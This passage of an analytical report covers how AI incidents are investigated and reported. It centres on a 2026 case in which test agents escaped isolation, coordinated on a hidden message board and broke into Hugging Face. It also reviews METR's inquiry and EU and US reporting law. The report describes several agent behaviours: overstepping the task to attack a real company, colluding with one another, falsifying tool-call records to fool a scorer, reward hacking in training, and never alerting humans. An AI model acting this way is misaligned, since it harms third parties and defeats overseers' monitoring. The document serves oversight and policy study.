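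A model may act differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, which is a weakness of all these experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays for this reason. Edited transcripts also contain the model's earlier misconduct, which it may simply continue.

### Reviewing failures in hospitals

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review individual cases that went badly, to learn from them without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to failures and near misses involving clinical AI.

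They divide the work between two groups. A clinician fills in 12 fields, including the input, the output, the potential harm and the output that would have been safe. An investigator then adds what she can about ten more:

- who owns the tool
- its approved use
- its actual use in this case
- whether it was approved, on trial or unapproved
- the exact version and configuration
- where the source data came from and whether anything was missing
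- whether logs were available
- whether monitoring should have caught the failure
- who is able to make the correction
- whether a missing record or failed control is itself a weakness of the institution.

The last field is a good idea because it gives a hospital that can't find its logs a problem to fix. The review still goes ahead without the logs.

The reviewers then classify the case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. For the missed allergy, the trigger might be a long record that mentions the allergy only once, and the mechanism might be a word limit that caused the summary to omit it. The effect on care was a prescription for a dangerous drug. The corrective action could be ordinary software that compares every summary with the patient's allergy list. Mui and colleagues recommend similar fixed checks in their own examples, including one for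 methotrexate after a model recommended refilling a daily prescription that should probably have been weekly.

The framework has had very little testing. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Agreement between people who helped design a framework doesn't show that other people would agree, or that the reviews would prevent harm. Mui and colleagues say the framework still needs prospective validation.

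### Cause and responsibility

The replays point to the word limit as a cause of the omission, but they don't show who should answer for it. The supplier wrote the line, the hospital accepted the update, a manager may have set the doctor's workload, and the doctor approved the summary. To judge each of them, an outsider needs to know what their duties were, what they knew and what they could have done differently.

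The replays can help with the last of these. At a failure rate of 6%, 50 test runs on a record like this one would have had about a 95% chance of exposing the problem. If the supplier tested the update only on short records, that is a reason to hold it partly responsible. The doctor's 25-second review is easier to excuse if she had 60 summaries to approve before her first patient than if she had five.

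Some causes are nobody's fault. The patient's record was 40 pages long because she had been ill for years, and a shorter one might have given the model less to choose from. People can also fail in their duties without causing harm. If the tool had happened to include every allergy, the supplier would still have failed in its duty by releasing the update untested.

Mui and colleagues want reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", with a named owner and a deadline for every correction. Staff may speak more openly if they don't fear punishment, and the law may protect material from reviews that qualify. But a patient who wants to know who was responsible may then need a separate inquiry that can reach its own judgement.

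## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The AI agents under test should have had no contact with each other or with the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, according to its technical report, and told the public the next day.

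OpenAI investigated the incident and also let three outside researchers investigate it, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The researchers reported their findings on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own post-mortem (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### What METR asked for and what it got

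On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. One set is about the behaviour:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they deceive people, or collude with each other?
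- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

METR's other set of questions asked about causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

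The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside OpenAI, only under test, or never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
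7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but was not asked why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

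METR's access also fell short of its proposal, though less so than its scope.

| METR's proposal | What the researchers got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model. |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, plus a copy of the board with over 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
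| Searches of the training data | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report, except the general scope and terms of the work.

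### Models and inputs

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122, or about 10%, of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the message board. Its share of the attack could be lower because its agents were less likely to join after finding the board.

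This is a good account of which models took part, but an incomplete record of their versions. The public report calls the main model only "HPIM", short for "highly-persistent internal model", and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model while preserving the evidence, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could replay the incident with the model mainly responsible, as Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later did with Mythos 5.

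Replays would have helped check OpenAI's claim that models can become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they run with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. If so, the system version mattered a great deal, because the same weights would be much safer in a product than in the test. The outside researchers thought OpenAI's usual cybersecurity filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was beyond their remit.

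The inputs are clearer. Nearly all the agents, and perhaps all, had received tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The instructions told them to exploit one specified weakness in each target and said that other approaches would fail. Once an agent found the message board, it also received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated these as instructions.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which seems to have contributed to the misbehaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the board, so they came up more than 40 times as often, relative to their number, as the others. Agents with easy tasks had less reason to ask for help, which supports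 the explanation that agents looked for another way when they got stuck.

OpenAI's report also covers the training, which the outside researchers could not examine. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from earlier runs and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original instead, and the training process rewarded it. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply in one of these runs. This account of how the behaviour developed is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

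### How much the records captured

On their first two visits, the researchers worked with up to 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

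The researchers had already asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time, and they agreed to go ahead if the report described the gap. After the test showed how large the gap was, OpenAI invited them back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the records, which was their most important finding about concealment.

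They repeated the check on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts:

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

From this they concluded that they had the transcripts of agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but that these transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps or ended early. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, since by the usual sampling rule one miss in 100 messages shows only that less than about 4.7% of the activity came from agents whose transcripts were missing. The second is about right, although with 100 messages the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

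The check also covers only what was on the board. Agents sometimes shared files elsewhere, though the researchers' searches suggested this was a small part of their communication. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control over the system that hosted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited many messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

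### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the researchers had to work them out to answer the question about the sequence of events.

They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They assumed that all steps between two such moments took equally long. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would estimate that step 120 happened at about 14:10.

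To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because the method works best where agents checked the time often. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by at most a few minutes.

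The estimated times are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack on 11 July, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method spread to the others, but an error in the times could also explain that order. Ordinary timestamps in the log would have shown the actual order.

### Falsified tool calls

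When an agent uses a tool, its transcript normally shows the command and the result. Some agents found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

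The agents' written reasoning suggests they were trying to fool an automated scorer. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI ran no such check. The researchers found very little reasoning about hiding things from people, but a false entry also misleads human readers.

The true share is probably above 7%, because the search missed several cases that the researchers found in other ways. Skilful falsification might also leave no trace. The researchers argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect concealment, the investigation should have found some intermediate attempts. This is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of evidence.

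The outside researchers found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and guessed that a scoring model would have read transcripts like those. OpenAI's report appears to disagree, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate these records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both statements could be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a separate record that the agents couldn't influence. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the software had written it, which is consistent with the researchers seeing many attempts to edit old entries but no successes. Under this second reading, the logs would be unaltered, but some entries would have been false from the start, and a monitor could still be wrong about which command had run.

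The two statements don't necessarily conflict, but OpenAI's is too vague to be reassuring. The company could clear this up by stating whether its monitors read the same transcripts it gave the researchers. OpenAI had seen the researchers' draft before publication, but they had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

### AI agents did most of the reading

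Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers had AI agents read them. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

The researchers describe this as a serious limitation. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

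The message count and the existence of falsified entries are fairly solid findings, because the researchers could inspect the material directly. The agents' motives are less certain. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the analysis tagged 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents, but the researchers had no time to check these tags in detail.

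Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The exact count may be wrong, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

### The alerts OpenAI received

The outside researchers could not assess how OpenAI had handled the failure, so the evidence comes from OpenAI's own report.

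| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The report mentions no response. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and fixed weaknesses. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. |
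| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged more unusual activity, which responders linked to ExploitGym. | OpenAI began stopping the runs. |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. |

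OpenAI made the connection one day after the 19 July alert, nine days after the first break-in, 23 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after the observation in May. The delay after the June alert is the hardest to excuse, because responders had identified both the test and the message board two weeks before the attack.

OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance. But responders had known about it since 27 June. The report doesn't explain why the information didn't reach those leaders, or who decided that the tests could resume. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

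OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outsider could test this claim by running the monitors on the old transcripts, including those with falsified entries, and on ordinary runs to count the false alarms.

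Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The outside researchers suspected some external process had ended the runs but did not know what it was. OpenAI's report does not explain the stoppage either. If somebody at OpenAI stopped the agents, that person may have known something was wrong a week before the company made the connection.

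### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face had its own records, and it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what had happened. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's timeline shows a similar duration, with the break-in lasting from early on 11 July until 13 July. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts support this.

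Hugging Face could count only the 17,600 actions that reached its own systems, while the 70,000 messages and files were exchanges among the agents. The recorded actions average about 25 per agent across 700 agents, but some agents did far more than others, and some may have worked on the attack without contacting Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's records were most useful for establishing who was responsible. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. The companies had been in contact on 17 July. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, comparing records could have revealed the connection three days earlier.

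### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the message boards in May and the compromise of its own systems on 19 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's response, although the June alert is among the most damaging facts in the case. The researchers depended on OpenAI for all their data from inside the company. They also accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, though METR took no payment.

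OpenAI could also influence the text. It commented on several drafts, and the researchers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Their private report had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. They also admit they worried that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

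These are good reasons not to treat the report as a verdict on OpenAI, but weaker reasons to doubt its account of the agents. The researchers published embarrassing findings, described the limits of their evidence, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They value having arrived while OpenAI was still investigating, because they could question staff and influence which data the company collected. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The best argument for their view is that outsiders showed OpenAI's first selection of data was inadequate, and the company replaced it with a much better one.

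### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR obtained better terms for its next investigation, which concerns the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. In September, Anthropic said METR would have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

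If the eight weeks began with the announcement on 9 September, they ended in early November. METR appears not to have published any findings from this inquiry by early December. It may have extended the work, or Anthropic may still be reviewing a draft.

METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of an internal document from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the document, so Anthropic had less to protect.

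In October 2026 Anthropic started to give a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The following month METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

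## What the law makes companies record and report

METR could investigate at OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. Legal duties apply whether or not a company agrees, but they cover much less than an investigator would want to know, and some of the most useful ones had not taken effect by December 2026.

The table compares the main laws written for AI. In the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and some safety components of products. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most powerful ones. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The American state laws apply to developers of frontier models.

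| Question | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom? | The provider, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office. The deployer tells the provider first. | The provider, to the AI Office | The developer, to the state |
| **Incidents:** what triggers a report? | A serious incident | A serious incident, which in the code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | A "critical safety incident" |
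| By when? | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois: 72 hours |
| **Inputs** | Automatic logs, with contents mostly left open | Code: the inputs that contributed to the incident | Not a required part of the report |
| **Failure handling** | Investigation, risk assessment and corrective action | Code: updates every four weeks and a final report | A brief description of the event |
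| **Versions** | Technical documentation gives the version and relevant changes | Code: the model involved | No separate version record in the report |
| How long must records last? | Logs: at least six months. Technical documentation: ten years | Code: five years | California: five years for the originals of published documents that the developer redacted |
| When do the duties start? | Mostly 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | California: 1 January 2026. The others: the beginning of 2027 |

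The shoe shop's assistant probably falls outside all of these rules, because it only answers customers' questions and the shop didn't develop the model. The shop's other system scores customers who want to pay in instalments. It would probably be high-risk, because the AI Act puts assessments of people's creditworthiness in that category.

### Logs under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must make each system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, so the Act doesn't specify exactly what most systems must log.

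The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. The third paragraph of *Article 12* requires the logs to cover at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. These records would help someone the system wrongly identified, but they would be less useful for finding out why it missed someone, because the logs don't have to include inputs that produced no match.

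The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duties. If the shop controls the data that goes into its instalment model, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless data-protection law or another law sets a different period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* shows the same six-month minimum for providers.

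Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the instalment software runs on its supplier's servers, the shop may have no logs to keep.

Six months is also short, because a customer who learns only after seven months why the shop refused her could find that it had lawfully deleted the record of her income. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. An investigator in the second year might therefore be able to identify the model version that scored her but not the information it had received about her.

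### The EU's postponement

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

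The Act will apply to a high-risk system released before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the shop's supplier released its credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the logging duty might never apply, and other copies of the model could still go on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

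### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

Suppose these rules were fully in force, the hospital's summarising tool counted as high-risk, and the patient with the penicillin allergy had died on 8 October. The hospital would have to tell the supplier immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 73* would require the supplier to report the death as soon as it established or suspected that the tool had caused it. If the supplier learned of the death the same day, the report would be due by 18 October at the latest. The supplier could send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It would also have to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

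The deadline is less clear if the hospital waits a week before calling the supplier. The ten days run from the date the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the hospital's knowledge counts, the supplier has three days left.

Article 73 also protects evidence by barring the provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. This wouldn't clearly prevent the hospital from going back to version 11 to protect other patients, because the rule concerns the provider's investigations. But the supplier should not overwrite version 12 with an experimental repair before telling the authorities.

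If the tool were legally a medical device, the AI Act would require a report only for infringements of fundamental rights. The EU's medical-device rules would cover the death instead.

The reporting duty in Article 73 seems to cover few systems, if any, at present. The postponement did not cover the duty, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and systems released before then are mostly exempt unless their design changes.

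Companies also lack final guidance on how to report incidents, as only a draft seems to be public. The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue the guidance. It published the draft that September, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. One of the template's five sections covers data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

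Providers must also keep collecting and reviewing experience with their systems after release, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and deployers must pass on relevant information. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

#### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since the July amendments, it also supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A shop that uses another company's model would normally deal with a national authority instead.

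The AI Office can order a company whose system it supervises to give it access, explain how the system works and retain any data the Office considers necessary. An order to retain data could be more useful than a general six-month rule, provided it arrives before the company deletes anything.

The AI Office can also inspect premises, question staff and fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. A company that ignores a formal order for information can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or €5 million for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

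### The code for general-purpose models

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this phrase into deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
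- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies have had a form for these reports since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

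The code's requirements come closest to the questions an investigator would ask. It calls for a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. It also calls for related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. Companies that haven't signed the code must still report serious incidents, but they can show compliance another way.

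The reporting deadline depends on when the five days start. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on 20 July, so five days from then would have ended on 25 July. If OpenAI had taken another month to make the connection, it could have argued that it had another month to report.

### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadlines. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours when their laws take effect at the start of 2027.

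New York's much shorter deadline won't produce many more reports, because the three laws define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what a report must contain as little more than the date and a brief summary. A developer could comply without giving the prompts, the system version or the time it took to stop the model.

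Federal requirements are even weaker. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that committed them to four layers of controls and audits. In October, after the disclosures about Anthropic's models, the White House demanded that AI companies report such incidents. But Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", in which agents escape their limits.

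Two incidents show how companies report when they have no clear deadline. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. It later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The EU's rule allowing an incomplete first report is meant for cases like this, where a company is still investigating. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in an outside firm's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

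### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. It has three conditions:

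1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on specified targets rather than to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They considered the third condition the hardest to meet.

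The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported the falsified tool calls. The automated scorer that the agents tried to fool might count as part of OpenAI's monitoring. Catastrophic risk is still a matter of judgement, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side.

A legal test like this also discourages early reports. OpenAI could not have known on 20 July whether its agents had falsified their records, because finding out took weeks of work. As Arnold and Llerena point out, reporting is supposed to produce such information, so it makes little sense to require the information before a report is due.

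OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but people disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta set out the argument that it did not, because the break-in arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, such as serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

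The Commission's guidelines support the wider reading of the Act's definition because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code's five-day deadline also supports it because it covers cyberattacks. But neither changes the definition, so a court could still decide that stealing four private code repositories was not serious harm to property.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The dispute could affect the investigation, because a company that reports voluntarily can argue that no rule specified how much it had to disclose.

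### What cars and medical devices add

Older American reporting systems show that a regulator can routinely ask about software versions. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or advanced driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. An amendment in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes.

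The crash form has separate fields for the versions of the driving system, its hardware and its software. If a company claims that its entries are confidential, the regulator still sees them, but they may be redacted for the public. A similar arrangement would work for AI incidents, letting a frontier developer give a state the exact model version and system prompt without publishing either.

Reports on medical devices identify the device by details such as its model, serial or lot number and its unique device identifier. The report form has no dedicated field for the software version, but software sold on its own without packaging must include the version number in its identifier. This works well as long as the manufacturer changes the number with every update, though the number would not necessarily reveal a changed prompt or a new data source.

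Medical-device law also requires deployers to report incidents. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. It must keep its file on the event for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer.

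Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The AI Act and the state AI laws generally don't require companies to report such near misses.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the public learned of recent incidents mainly because researchers, AI companies, their victims and government evaluators chose to disclose them. It wants lawmakers to change the state and EU rules in seven ways:

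1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of finding out whose agent took an action.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report.
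7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports much of this list. The break-in happened during an internal test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. The outside researchers had to estimate the order of events because their transcripts lacked ordinary timestamps. A rule on preserving data could require timestamps with little added burden. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were when it cut off their access on 13 July, but OpenAI made the connection a week later.

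The benefit of reporting near misses is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff found a message board on 27 June and decided that the test could continue. They might not have recognised it as a near miss, and an official receiving a report would have had only two weeks to understand it and intervene before the attack. Such reports would probably be more useful for spotting patterns across companies. For example, several developers might each have seen agents escape from a test once and thought it was a fluke.

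The independent investigations that GovAI calls for would make the biggest difference to the four families of question. EU law requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident, but it doesn't require an independent investigation. METR's terms at OpenAI excluded how the company had handled its alerts, but a mandatory investigation need not have that limit.

### Incidents beyond frontier models

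Even with all seven changes, the rules would mostly concern a few large developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this leaves out too much. The paper responds to regulation in New York, where the RAISE Act defines a frontier model by the money and computing power used to train it.

A regulator can learn little from these thresholds about what an agent can do once somebody connects it to a bank account or lets it control a computer. Matias and Zhang would look at the agent's autonomy, tools and setting. They cite a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread.

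When a company runs an open model on its own computers, the developer can't see what happens and so has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the deployer. This change would matter to people harmed by an AI system, because the deployer often has the only record of what the system received.

They also warn that there are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. If New York asked every hospital in the state to report its AI incidents, the hospitals would probably define "incident" in different ways.

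### The case against wider duties

Wider duties would cost money and burden small companies most. The shop's wrong promise cost its customer $14 in postage. If an official report took an employee three hours, the shop would spend more on wages than the customer lost. The EU has acknowledged in a regulation that complying with the AI Act has been a heavier burden than expected, and the regulation simplifies several requirements for smaller businesses.

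Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The postponement leaves the logging and reporting duties intact, but keeping logs for six months is one of the Act's cheaper duties, so an objection to the overall burden is weak evidence against that duty in particular.

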